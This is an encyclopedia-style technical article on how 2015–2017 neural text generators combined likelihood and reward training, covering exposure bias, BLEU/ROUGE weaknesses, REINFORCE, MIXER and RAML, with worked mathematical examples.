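# Mixed maximum-likelihood and reinforcement training in neural text generation, 2015–2017

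## How text generators were trained, and why researchers added rewards

Mixed maximum-likelihood and reinforcement training is a family of methods for training neural networks that write text. Likelihood training, also called maximum-likelihood or cross-entropy training, adjusts the network to give high probability, word by word, to text that people wrote. In reward training, the network produces its own text, a program scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the network to raise the expected score. A mixed objective is any procedure that uses both, either one after the other or together. Between 2015 and 2017, researchers tried mixed objectives on systems that summarized news, translated, captioned images and held conversations, partly because they were dissatisfied with likelihood training and partly because reward training worked poorly by itself.

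### One word at a time

The usual design in 2015 was the encoder-decoder, a pair of recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) introduced the design as a component that scored phrases for an older kind of translation system. A few months later, in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), Sutskever, Vinyals and Le used an encoder-decoder alone to translate whole English sentences into French.

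Their encoder takes in the source sentence word by word and ends with 8,000 numbers that stand for the whole of it. The decoder starts from those numbers and computes a probability for each of the 80,000 words in its vocabulary. The system picks one word and feeds it back into the decoder, which updates its hidden state and computes 80,000 new probabilities. This goes on until the pick is a special end-of-sentence symbol. If $x$ is the source and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the output words, the probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities along the way:

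$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)$$

A text generator can use a model's probabilities to choose words in more than one way. Greedy generation takes the most probable word at every step. Sampled generation draws each word at random according to the probabilities, so the same source can give a different sentence each time.

Greedy generation picks the most probable word at each step, so it can miss a more probable sequence. Suppose the decoder gives "A" a probability of 0.5 as the first word and "The" 0.4, but the most probable second word has probability 0.3 after "A" and 0.9 after "The". Greedy generation takes "A" and produces a pair of words with probability 0.15, when starting with "The" would have given 0.36. Beam search makes such misses less likely. It keeps a small number of partial sentences (the beam size), extends each with every word in the vocabulary,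 and discards all but the most probable. A beam size of two would have kept "The" in this example.

Text generators cannot search every possible sentence. Stahlberg (2019), in *Neural Machine Translation*, points out that a vocabulary of 32,000 words allows more translations of up to twenty words than there are atoms in the observable universe. Searching them all might not be desirable either, since he also reports that more exhaustive search often makes translations worse. The most probable sentence under the model is not necessarily the best one. A little search does help. When Sutskever and his co-authors combined five networks, their score on BLEU, an automatic measure of translation quality, rose from 33.00 with a beam of one to 34.50 with a beam of two and 34.81 with a beam of twelve. A comparison between two training methods therefore means little unless both systems generate their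 text in the same way.

### Likelihood training

To train the network, researchers need pairs of sources and human-written references. For each pair the likelihood loss is

$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)$$

where the $y_t$ are now the words of the reference. A reference word with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss. One with probability 0.5 adds about 0.7, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training changes the network's parameters in small steps that lower the total.

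The words to the right of the bar in that formula also come from the reference. Suppose the reference is "police arrested two men". To compute the loss on "two", the training program feeds the decoder "police arrested", even if the decoder's own second word would have been "shot". This method is called teacher forcing and is usually credited to Williams and Zipser (1989), *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*. It makes training efficient because every position in every reference supplies both the correct next word and the correct words before it.

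Researchers usually report the loss as perplexity, $\exp(L/T)$, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 10,000 words has a perplexity of 10,000. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, give 50 as the perplexity of a good model trained on one of their datasets. Lower perplexity often goes with better output. When Sutskever and his co-authors reversed the word order of their source sentences, perplexity fell from 5.8 to 4.7 and BLEU rose from 25.9 to 30.6. But perplexity is measured under teacher forcing, so it describes how well the model predicts the next word of a human text, while a translator in use has to continue its own output.

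### The first complaint: exposure bias

At generation time there is no reference text, so the decoder continues from its own output. Suppose a summarizer has just produced "the minister said the the". Its training texts almost never contained "the the", so training did little to set sensible probabilities for the next word, and a second mistake becomes more likely than the first was. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, warned that early mistakes could grow quickly in this way. Ranzato and his co-authors called this mismatch between training and generation exposure bias.

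Scheduled sampling, the remedy in the Bengio paper, keeps the likelihood loss but changes the input. At each position, the decoder randomly receives either the reference's previous word or one of its own, and the share of its own words grows as training proceeds. On image captions, this raised BLEU from 28.8 to 30.6. Using only the model's own words lowered BLEU to 11.2, so the reference words were clearly useful too.

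Ranzato and colleagues objected that the remedy still used the reference word at each position as the target, whatever the model had written before it. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has produced "I took a walk", the loss pushes the model to write "walk" a second time. They wanted a training signal that depended on the sentence the model had written.

Researchers still disagree about how much harm exposure bias does. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had models continue either human-written openings or openings the models had generated. If exposure bias were serious, the human openings should have led to much better continuations. The continuations were only somewhat better, and the damage did not seem to build up as the text went on. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion,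 using a formal measure under which teacher-forced models do accumulate errors, and argues that perplexity does not capture those errors. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) treats exposure bias as a symptom of an ordinary failure to generalize, possibly caused by teacher forcing. Given this disagreement, a better score after reward training is not by itself evidence that the reward corrected exposure bias.

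### The second complaint: the loss counts words, the test scores texts

If the reference translation is "the police arrested two men in paris on friday", a translation that opens with "on friday" could still be a good sentence. But the likelihood loss at the first position depends only on the probability the model gives to "the", so any probability it gives to "on" increases the loss. Researchers instead evaluated finished systems by comparing whole outputs with references, using BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries.

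Both scores count shared runs of words. BLEU asks what fraction of the output's single words, two-word runs, three-word runs and four-word runs also occur in the reference. It takes the geometric mean of the four fractions and multiplies it by a penalty if the output is too short. ROUGE-2, the version that Ranzato and his co-authors used, works from the other side and asks what fraction of the reference's two-word runs turn up in the output. Here are three outputs against the Paris reference, with both scores on a scale of 0 to 100:

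| Output | 1-word runs | 2-word runs | 3-word runs | 4-word runs | BLEU | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| two men arrested the police in paris on friday | 9 of 9 | 5 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 1 of 6 | 41.5 | 62.5 |
| officers detained a pair of men in paris friday | 4 of 9 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 | 25.0 |
| in paris on friday | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 28.7 | 37.5 |

The top sentence has the arrest backwards and wins easily. The second has the facts right and scores zero on BLEU, because a single zero wipes out a geometric mean. The third is a fragment without a verb. Every run in it matches, and only the length penalty keeps it from a perfect BLEU score. (Researchers normally pool the counts over a whole test set, and sometimes over several references per sentence, which makes zeros rare. The blindness to meaning remains.)

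BLEU's flaws were well known before anyone trained neural translators on it. In *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in Machine Translation Research* (2006), Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn took a real 18-word translation and cut it between any two neighbouring words that did not appear together in a reference translation. Shuffling the pieces cannot lower the score, because every matching sequence of words stays intact. This gave at least 40,320 orderings that score as well as the original, most of them gibberish. They also looked at a 2005 evaluation in which the system that human judges ranked first came sixth on BLEU.

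In that case, however, English speakers had edited the top system's output by hand. Among the other six entries, all automatic and of the same general type, BLEU correlated closely with the judges' ratings of adequacy ($R^2$ of 0.87, against 0.14 with the edited system included). Callison-Burch and colleagues suggested that BLEU might be valid only for comparing systems that are similar enough. This is a drawback in a training target, because a network with millions of parameters may well reach high scores by producing text unlike the text on which people checked the score.

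### Using the score as a reward

Training on BLEU or ROUGE also poses a mathematical problem. Likelihood training uses the gradient, which measures how the loss changes when a parameter changes slightly. But a small change in a parameter usually leaves the chosen words, and therefore the score, unchanged. When a word does change, the score jumps, so there is no useful gradient.

Reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from rewards, offers a way round this. Its terms carry over directly. The network is the policy, meaning the rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation. An action is the choice of the next word. The reward is the score of the finished text, which arrives once, at the end. Sampled generation supplies the trial and error. The method most of the 2015–2017 papers started from is REINFORCE, from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical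 Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. If $J$ is the expected reward, $\theta$ the network's parameters and $r(y)$ the reward for a sampled text $y$, then

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\Big[(r(y)-b)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)\Big]$$

The training procedure samples a text from the model, scores it, and subtracts $b$ from the score. It then raises the probability of every word in the sample if the result is positive, or lowers it if the result is negative. The size of the change is proportional to the result. This requires only the slope of the model's own log-probabilities, which is easy to compute. The reward enters only as a number, so any score can be used.

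The term $b$ is the baseline, an estimate of the expected reward. BLEU is never negative, so without a baseline every sample would become more probable, even bad ones, and the model would improve only because good samples rose faster. With a baseline of 0.20, a sample that scores 0.30 becomes more probable and one that scores 0.12 becomes less probable. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average gradient, but it makes individual gradient estimates less noisy. Ranzato and his co-authors, who used one sample per source, predicted the baseline from the decoder's hidden state with a small linear model. A single score for a whole sentence still gives little information about which words were good, and noise remained a problem. Shi, Keneshloo and colleagues (2020) list high variance and unstable training among the method's drawbacks in *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence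 Models*.

The REINFORCE gradient becomes the likelihood gradient if the reference replaces the sampled text and 1 replaces $r(y)-b$. REINFORCE therefore amounts to likelihood training on the model's own output, weighted by $r(y)-b$, which can be negative. In principle, this addresses both complaints about likelihood training, since the model is trained on its own output and the training target is the score that researchers report.

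### Two different failures

A network with random parameters produces random words. Ranzato and his co-authors count $W^T$ possible outputs for a vocabulary of $W$ words and a text of $T$ words. For a ten-word headline and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, that is $10^{40}$. Practically every sample scores close to zero, and the baseline is close to zero too, so the gradient provides almost no useful information. In their experiments, REINFORCE never converged in a reasonable time when it started from random parameters. Likelihood training beforehand makes good samples much more likely. At a perplexity of 50, the model is in effect choosing among $50^{10}$ headlines, or about $10^{17}$, and its samples are mostly recognizable language, with some better than others. Their method, MIXER, starts from such a model.

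The other failure happens to models that had this good start. Sampling works, the samples receive different rewards, and the score rises as intended, but the text gets worse because some bad sentences also score well and training finds some of those sentences. The best-known case is the 2017 news summarizer of Paulus and colleagues. Training on the reward alone made its summaries less readable, and Shi and colleagues credit the mixed loss with improving readability.

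Papers and later summaries often use "reinforcement learning alone does not work" to describe two failures that look different in a training log and need different fixes. In the first, the reward stays flat, and likelihood training beforehand can be enough to make it rise. In the second, the model has already had likelihood training and the reward rises, so the log looks like success. Keeping a likelihood term during reward training might help, as might a better reward.

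## What the combined objectives optimize

At each word, likelihood training and REINFORCE update the network in almost the same way, but they differ in the target word and the size of the update. Over many updates, these differences produce very different models.

### The two gradients at the output layer

At each position the decoder first computes a raw score for every word in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities $p$ that add up to 1. Let $\mathbf{1}(v)$ be a list of zeros with a single 1 at word $v$. Ranzato and colleagues give the gradient of each loss with respect to the raw scores:

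$$\text{likelihood:}\quad p-\mathbf{1}(\text{reference word})$$

$$\text{REINFORCE:}\quad (r-b)\,\big(p-\mathbf{1}(\text{sampled word})\big)$$

Training moves the scores in the direction opposite to the gradient of the loss. For example, say the model gives "arrested" a probability of 0.5, "shot" 0.3 and "saw" 0.2 after "police", and the next word in the reference is "arrested". Likelihood training raises the score of "arrested" by 0.5 and lowers the other two by 0.3 and 0.2. REINFORCE first draws a word from the model. If that word is "shot", and the finished sentence receives a reward of 0.30 against a baseline of 0.20, the update raises "shot" by 0.07 and lowers "arrested" by 0.05 and "saw" by 0.02. All of these changes are multiplied by the learning rate.

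If the reward for the sentence is only 0.12, the signs flip. "Shot" goes down by 0.056, while "arrested" goes up by 0.04 and "saw" by 0.016. "Arrested" gains the most only because it was already the most probable of the other words. A low reward is evidence against the sampled sentence, but it does not show which word would have been better.

Averaged over many samples, REINFORCE raises the score of word $v$ by

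$$p(v)\,\big(Q(v)-V\big)$$

where $Q(v)$ is the average reward of sentences that continue with $v$ and $V$ is the average reward of all continuations. The factor $p(v)$ has large effects. Take a word that would improve the reward by 0.5 but has a probability of 0.001. If it is the reference word, likelihood training pushes it up by 0.999. REINFORCE pushes it up by 0.0005 on average, and even that comes as one sizeable push in about a thousand samples, with almost nothing in between. This makes a start from random parameters even harder. It also suggests that reward training of a likelihood-trained model will mostly reshuffle words that the model already considers likely.

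Maximum-likelihood training and REINFORCE also converge to different word probabilities. If human writers continue with "arrested" 70% of the time and "held" 30% of the time, the average likelihood gradient is zero when the model's probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. The average REINFORCE gradient is zero only when every word that still has some probability leads to the same expected reward, which usually means that only one word has any probability.

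### Ways of combining them

The simplest combination is to train on likelihood first and on reward afterwards. Ranzato and colleagues mention earlier systems for vision and speech recognition that did this. The second stage's objective contains no likelihood term, so human text affects the result only by setting the starting point for reward training.

Another option is to divide each text by position. MIXER, the method of Ranzato and colleagues, applies the likelihood loss to the early words and REINFORCE to the later ones, so at first the model learns to finish sentences that a person began. The boundary then moves towards the start until REINFORCE covers the whole text.

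A weighted sum keeps both losses active throughout training. The total loss is the reward loss plus $w$ times the likelihood loss, where $w$ is the mixing weight. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) write it as $\gamma L_{rl}+(1-\gamma)L_{ml}$, and dividing by $\gamma$ gives $w=(1-\gamma)/\gamma$. They added the likelihood term hoping it would keep the summaries natural as ROUGE rose.

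Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2017), in *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, also tried a weighted sum, but with a different reward loss. Their system generates a set of candidates for each source, usually 16, and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Training then lowers the average of 1 − BLEU under the rescaled probabilities. This loss depends only on how the candidates compare with each other, so training could become unstable when the researchers added the human reference to the set. The model could learn to give low probability to nearly everything while keeping the reference slightly ahead, so they left the reference out. A likelihood term can't be improved this way, because it depends on the reference's actual probability.

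Training can also alternate between the losses. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained negotiating chatbots with one likelihood update on human dialogues after every four reward updates. When the steps are small, this approximates a weighted sum, with $w$ determined by the schedule and the learning rates. Edunov and colleagues tested a rule that chooses the loss for each example. It applies the reward loss if the model predicts the reference at least as well as a fixed likelihood-trained model does, and the likelihood loss otherwise. This rule limits how much worse the model can become at predicting human text, whereas a weighted sum allows any decline that a large enough gain in reward offsets.

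Finally, the training procedure can include likelihood in the reward by adding some multiple of the log-probability that a fixed likelihood-trained model gives each sampled text. This term favours models whose own texts are probable under the fixed model and does not directly use the human references, whereas a weighted sum favours models that give human texts high probability. Penalties for departing from a pretrained model, which later became common, are closely related. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the identity by which such a penalty equals this log-probability term plus a bonus for spreading probability over many outputs.

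### Where pure reward training leads

For one source text, the expected reward is $\sum_y p(y)\,r(y)$, the average of the rewards weighted by the model's probabilities. An average cannot exceed its largest value, so the expected reward is maximized only when all the probability is on the highest-scoring output (or shared among outputs that tie for the top score). Even if the best translation scores 0.51 and the next best 0.50, the optimum puts all the probability on the best one.

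Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016) point out in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* that when the reward is similarity to a single known reference, the reward optimum puts all its probability on that reference. For a new source, however, the network cannot know which of several good texts the reference will be. The best policy is then to produce the output with the highest average score against all of them, which may be a text that no person has written.

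Suppose an editor is equally likely to write "police arrested two men" or "two men were held by police". The first headline would average 60 on ROUGE-2 and the second 67. The string "two men were held by police arrested two men" would score 100 whichever headline is the reference, because it contains every two-word sequence in both.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point, about later systems, that the expected-reward objective itself creates the pressure to concentrate on a few outputs. Better sampling or a better baseline would therefore help training reach the objective's optimum but would not change it.

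### What a likelihood term changes

Now add the likelihood term. Let $q(y)$ be the probability that a human writer would produce $y$ for this source. Training with a weighted sum maximizes

$$w\sum_y q(y)\log p(y)+\sum_y p(y)\,r(y)$$

where the probabilities must add up to 1. To find the maximum, suppose training moves a tiny amount of probability from one output to another. At the best $p$ no such move can help, so every output that has some probability must offer the same marginal gain. Call that common value $\lambda$. The marginal gain from output $y$ is the derivative of the objective with respect to $p(y)$, so

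$$\frac{w\,q(y)}{p(y)}+r(y)=\lambda\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad p(y)=\frac{w\,q(y)}{\lambda-r(y)}$$

wherever $q(y)$ is above zero. The value of $\lambda$ follows from the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. An output that no human would write has $q(y)=0$, and its marginal gain is just $r(y)$. It gets nothing if $r(y)$ is below $\lambda$. If its reward is high enough to equal $\lambda$, it takes whatever probability the other outputs leave over.

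Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, derived the same formula for AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, with a neural network's first guess at good moves in place of human text. They also showed that $\lambda$ lies between the largest value of $r(y)+w\,q(y)$ and the largest reward plus $w$, so a computer can find it by repeatedly halving the interval. They assumed $q$ is above zero for every option, but in text generation the outputs of concern are those where $q$ is zero.

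Here is an example with three possible outputs. A is fluent, with $q=0.7$ and a reward of 0.5. B is also fluent, with $q=0.3$ and a reward of 0.4. C is garbled and no person would write it, so $q=0$, but the scoring program gives it a reward of 0.8.

| Mixing weight | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reward only) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
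| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Likelihood only | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.47 |

For $w=0.1$, $\lambda$ equals C's reward of 0.8. A's probability is 0.07/0.3, or 0.23, B's is 0.03/0.4, or 0.08, and C's is the remaining 0.69. As $w$ grows, the probabilities of A and B increase until they sum to 1 at a $w$ of about 0.32, where C's probability reaches zero. For $w=0.5$, the equation gives a $\lambda$ of about 0.97, well above C's reward.

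Some probability goes to C at low weights because the likelihood term adds up log-probabilities of human texts only. Garbled text lowers that term only by taking probability away from A and B. If the model starts out matching human writers exactly, moving a little probability from A to C gains 0.3 in reward per unit and loses $w$ per unit in the weighted likelihood term. When $w$ is below 0.3, the move raises the combined objective, so a likelihood term can be present but have too small a weight to keep bad text out.

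The last column of the table shows that the expected reward at $w=0.5$ is only 0.474, against 0.470 for likelihood training alone. Nearly all the available gain came from C, so a weight that removes C also removes nearly all the gain. This is partly because A and B were given such similar rewards. If some fluent outputs scored much better than others, the reward term could raise the expected reward further by shifting probability toward them.

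At $w=0.2$, sampling from the model would produce garbled text 38% of the time. A thorough search for the most probable text would hide this problem, because A is still the most probable output and the search would return it every time.

The formula also implies a limit on diversity. Suppose the top output's reward exceeds the next best by $\Delta$. Since $\lambda$ is never smaller than the top reward, all the other outputs together can hold at most $w/\Delta$ of the probability, which is at most a third when $w=0.1$ and $\Delta=0.3$. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove a similar result for large language models rewarded for correct answers. With a fixed penalty for moving away from a reference distribution, a large enough lead in reward still puts nearly all the probability on a single way of solving the problem.

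Putting likelihood inside the reward gives a different result on the same example. The log-probability of C is minus infinity, so C gets no probability at any weight. The objective is still a plain average of the adjusted rewards, so the optimum again puts all the probability on one output, in this case A. B would get some probability only with an extra term that favours spreading probability across outputs, such as the bonus in the later penalties.

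The example treats the probability of each output as separately adjustable, but a real network computes all its outputs, for all sources, from the same parameters. Likelihood updates on thousands of other texts may therefore make garbled sentences less probable everywhere, but a trick that earns a high reward on one source, such as repeating a phrase, may also spread to the others. The example also ignores sampling noise. A likelihood-trained model might produce C once in a million samples, and REINFORCE cannot reward an output that is never sampled, so a short run of reward training may stop long before it finds C. There is also usually only one reference per source, so the network has to infer $q$ from similar sources. The calculation describes the best solution under the objective, which actual training may not reach.

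### Why weights from different papers do not compare

The published values of $w$ measure different things, even after each paper's symbol is converted, so comparing them does not show which worked best. The conversion itself is easy. Edunov and colleagues, for instance, put $\alpha$ on the likelihood loss and $1-\alpha$ on the reward loss, so their $w$ is $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$.

The reward's units are one reason. A program can report BLEU from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, and multiplying every reward by 100 has the same effect on the optimum as dividing $w$ by 100. In the example above, $w=0.5$ eliminates the garbled output, but if the rewards are 50, 40 and 80 instead of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, the same weight gives that output more than 98% of the probability. Lewis and colleagues use a third scale, on which a negotiator earns up to 10 points per dialogue.

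Text length matters because the log-probability of a text is a sum over its words. The news summaries in one dataset of Paulus and colleagues average 53 words or word-like units. If the likelihood loss is about 2 per word, the sum is about 106, and dividing by length gives 2 again. A ROUGE reward stays between 0 and 1 in both cases. The effect of $w$ can therefore change by a factor of about 50 depending on whether the code divides both losses by length, only one, or neither. Paulus and colleagues describe $\gamma$ as accounting for this difference in magnitude between the losses.

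Edunov and colleagues divide by length in a way that changes the reward loss itself, because they compute each candidate's probability from its average log-probability per word. If two 20-word candidates have average log-probabilities of −1 and −2 per word, the first is about 500 million times as likely as the second under the model's actual probabilities, but only 2.7 times as likely after the division. The reward loss therefore gives more weight to candidates that the model would almost never produce, and no choice of $w$ makes it equivalent to REINFORCE.

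With alternating updates, there is no published weight to convert. Lewis and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 for reward updates and 0.5 for likelihood updates. Combined with the four-to-one schedule, these rates suggest a $w$ of 1.25. But Lewis and colleagues also capped the size of each gradient, so the actual balance depends on how often the cap applied.

Comparing weights is safer within a single system, where everything else stays fixed. Across systems, a better measure might be $w$ divided by the typical difference in reward between good and bad outputs, or the relative sizes of the two objectives' gradients during training.

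### Putting the reward into the training targets

Norouzi and colleagues proposed a method that uses a reward without sampling from the model at all. Reward-augmented maximum likelihood, or RAML, keeps the likelihood loss and changes the texts it applies to. For a reference $y^*$, it draws a target $y$ from

$$s(y\mid y^*)=\frac{\exp\big(r(y,y^*)/\tau\big)}{Z}$$

and trains the network to predict $y$ as if a person had written it. $Z$ is the sum of the numerators over all possible outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature $\tau$ controls how far the targets stray. At a temperature of zero every target is the reference, and the method is ordinary likelihood training.

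In the experiments, the reward was minus the number of edits (insertions, deletions and substitutions) between the target and the reference. With $\tau=0.9$, each further edit makes a particular text about a third as likely to be the target. But there are so many more texts at larger distances that the program hardly ever draws the reference itself. To produce a target, it picks a number of edits and then makes that many random edits to the reference.

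If the reward objective includes a bonus for spreading probability, with weight $\tau$, its optimum is exactly $s$, the distribution that RAML also targets. A network that could represent any distribution would therefore reach $s$ under either method. The methods measure distance from $s$ differently. RAML penalizes a model for giving low probability to any likely target, while reward training penalizes it for producing texts that are unlikely under $s$. A network that cannot match $s$ exactly will tend to spread its probability widely under RAML and concentrate it on fewer texts under reward training.

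The gradient is the ordinary likelihood gradient, with a word of the edited text as the target, so it needs no baseline and does not shrink when the right word is improbable. Norouzi and colleagues could start training from random parameters. The targets also come from a fixed distribution, so a separate process can prepare them in advance. Norouzi and colleagues report that sampling from the model instead can double the time each gradient computation takes.

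They tested RAML on TIMIT, a set of recorded English sentences in which the system must identify the speech sounds. The error rate fell from 22.2% with likelihood training to 19.9% with $\tau=0.9$. The researchers were surprised that such heavily altered targets worked best. On English-to-French translation, where they used only substitutions, average BLEU rose only from 36.50 to 36.91 at the best temperature. Later results were mixed. In *Connecting the Dots Between MLE and RL for Sequence Prediction*, Tan, Hu and colleagues (2018) found that RAML raised BLEU from 31.99 to 32.51 on German-to-English translation. On headline writing, it raised ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, only from 36.11 to 36.30, about the size of the variation between runs.

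Unlike reward training, RAML does not train the model on its own output. The preceding words during training come from a randomly edited reference, and random edits are probably not the mistakes a trained model makes. Tan and colleagues describe the difference in terms of exploration. In their framework, likelihood training is reward training with a reward of 1 for the exact reference and minus infinity for everything else, so it explores nothing. RAML explores outputs near the reference. Reward training can in principle explore every output, but it has to process many bad samples to do so.

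RAML also needs a reward that a program can sample from. Edit distance allows this, but BLEU does not, because nobody can compute $Z$ over all possible sentences. Elbayad, Besacier and Verbeek handled such rewards in *Token-level and sequence-level loss smoothing for RNN language models* (2018) by sampling targets according to the number of substituted words, then giving more weight to those with a higher reward. This works if good texts lie close to the reference, but a negotiation, where the reward is the value of the final deal, has no reference to edit.

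Elbayad and colleagues view RAML as smoothing. Likelihood training puts all the target probability on one text, while RAML spreads some of it over neighbouring texts. They also tested a simpler kind of smoothing that doesn't score the whole text and only shares each word's target probability with words of similar meaning. On image captions, likelihood training alone reached a BLEU of 30.1, smoothing over texts with substituted words 31.2, and the word-by-word version 31.8 after an adjustment for rare words. For a stronger model that could focus on different parts of the image, the scores were 33.1, 32.7 and 33.3. At least on this task, much of the benefit may come from softer targets and little from the reward.

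RAML does not protect against a bad reward either. Applied to outputs A, B and C above with $\tau=0.1$, the formula would make the garbled text the target 94% of the time. Norouzi and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing a reward that is highest for the human reference.

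## MIXER: replacing likelihood with reward a few words at a time

Ranzato and three colleagues at Facebook's AI lab released MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce) in November 2015. Unlike RAML, which never trains a model on its own output, MIXER ends with the model generating almost every word it trains on. The researchers wanted to make REINFORCE usable for text, and their main difficulty was getting it started.

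### Why a random start earns almost nothing

In MIXER's headline-writing task, the vocabulary has 6,828 words, the reward is ROUGE-2, and the program cuts off output after 15 words. An untrained network gives every word about the same probability, so it seldom picks the end-of-sentence symbol and most samples run to the full 15 words. A 15-word sample contains 14 two-word sequences, and a typical ten-word reference contains nine. The chance of even one match is about 14 × 9 / 6,828², or one in 370,000. With 179,414 training pairs and one sample per pair, the network would get a reward above zero about once in every two passes through the data. Even then, REINFORCE would raise the probability of all 15 words in the sample, including the 13 that weren't part of the match.

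Likelihood training can bring a model's perplexity down to about 50, at which point the model typically gives the correct next word a probability of around 1 in 50. If it has to write only the last two words of a headline, it will get both right about once in 2,500 samples, and one of them much more often. A random model choosing from 10,000 words would get both right once in 100 million. MIXER therefore starts with a likelihood-trained model and at first has it write only the ends of texts.

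### The schedule

For headlines, the best settings were 20 epochs (passes through the training data) of likelihood training, followed by stages of five epochs. In each stage REINFORCE takes over two more words:

| Epochs | Words under likelihood | Words under REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 1–15 | none |
| 21–25 | 1–13 | 14–15 |
| 26–30 | 1–11 | 12–15 |
| 31–35 | 1–9 | 10–15 |
| 36–40 | 1–7 | 8–15 |
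| 41–45 | 1–5 | 6–15 |
| 46–50 | 1–3 | 4–15 |
| 51–55 | 1 | 2–15 |

One of the references in the test data is "greece risks bankruptcy without radical action". If that headline came up in epochs 46–50, the decoder would take "greece risks bankruptcy" from the reference, with the usual likelihood loss on those three words. It would then sample the remaining words, feeding each one back in as input. If it sampled "without action", the whole headline would contain three of the reference's five two-word sequences and score 60. If it sampled "if it fails", the score would be 40. With a baseline of 50, REINFORCE would make the first ending more probable and the second less probable.

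Captioning used the same settings as headlines. For translation, with a limit of 25 words, the researchers settled on 25 epochs of likelihood training, then switched three more words to reward training at each stage, for a total of eight reward stages and 65 epochs.

By the last stage, MIXER's likelihood loss covers a single word, so the objective is almost pure reward. Likelihood training determines where the search begins, but it hardly restrains the model by the end. In practice, the model probably stays near human text because the reward stages are short. The researchers also kept whichever model did best on a separate validation set, but this does not protect against a bad reward if the validation score and the reward are the same.

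### The learned baseline

Some source sentences are much easier than others, so a single average reward would make a poor baseline. MIXER instead uses a linear model that predicts the reward at each step from the decoder's hidden state, which depends on the source and the words generated so far. Ranzato and colleagues trained this model to minimize the squared difference between its prediction and the actual reward. To avoid a feedback loop between predictions and rewards, they did not backpropagate this error into the recurrent network.

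Every sampled word shares the same final reward, but the baseline can differ from word to word. If the baseline predicts a reward of 55 just before the decoder writes "if" and 42 just before it writes "fails", a final reward of 40 counts heavily against "if" and only slightly against "fails". Poor predictions slow down training, so the researchers named better ones as future work.

In *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) measured how much MIXER's baseline contributes. Their reward was CIDEr, a captioning score that counts shared runs of words and gives more weight to distinctive ones. Likelihood training scored 90.9, MIXER without a baseline 101.9, and MIXER with its learned baseline 104.9. They then replaced the learned baseline with the score of the model's own greedy caption for the same image, so that a sampled caption becomes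 more probable only if it scores higher than the greedy one. This raised CIDEr to 106.3 and removed the need to train a second model. According to *Goal-driven text descriptions for images* (2021), the self-critical version became the standard way to train captioning models.

### Three tasks and two other remedies

The headline data came from Gigaword, a collection of news articles, with the first sentence of each article as the source and its headline as the reference. The translation data consisted of about 153,000 pairs of German and English sentences from TED talk subtitles. The captioning data consisted of about 80,000 photographs from the MSCOCO dataset, each with five human captions. The headline decoder was a simple recurrent network with 128 hidden units. The other two decoders were LSTMs, recurrent networks that are better at retaining information over many steps, with 256 hidden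 units for translation and 512 for captioning.

These are the test scores with greedy generation:

| Task | Score | Likelihood | Data as demonstrator | End-to-end | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 12.78 | 16.22 |
| Translation | BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 17.77 | 20.73 |
| Captions | BLEU | 27.8 | 28.16 | 26.42 | 29.16 |

MIXER had the best score on every task. It improved on likelihood training by about 25% on headlines, 17% on translation and 5% on captions.

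Data as demonstrator is the older name for the idea behind scheduled sampling. *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models* (Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell, 2015) introduced it for forecasting physical systems and video textures, where a model predicting many steps ahead has to build on its own predictions. When the model drifts, the recorded data still supplies the correct value, because the value at step 10 is right whatever the model predicted for step 9. This doesn't hold for text, where the right tenth word of a sentence depends on the nine words before it.

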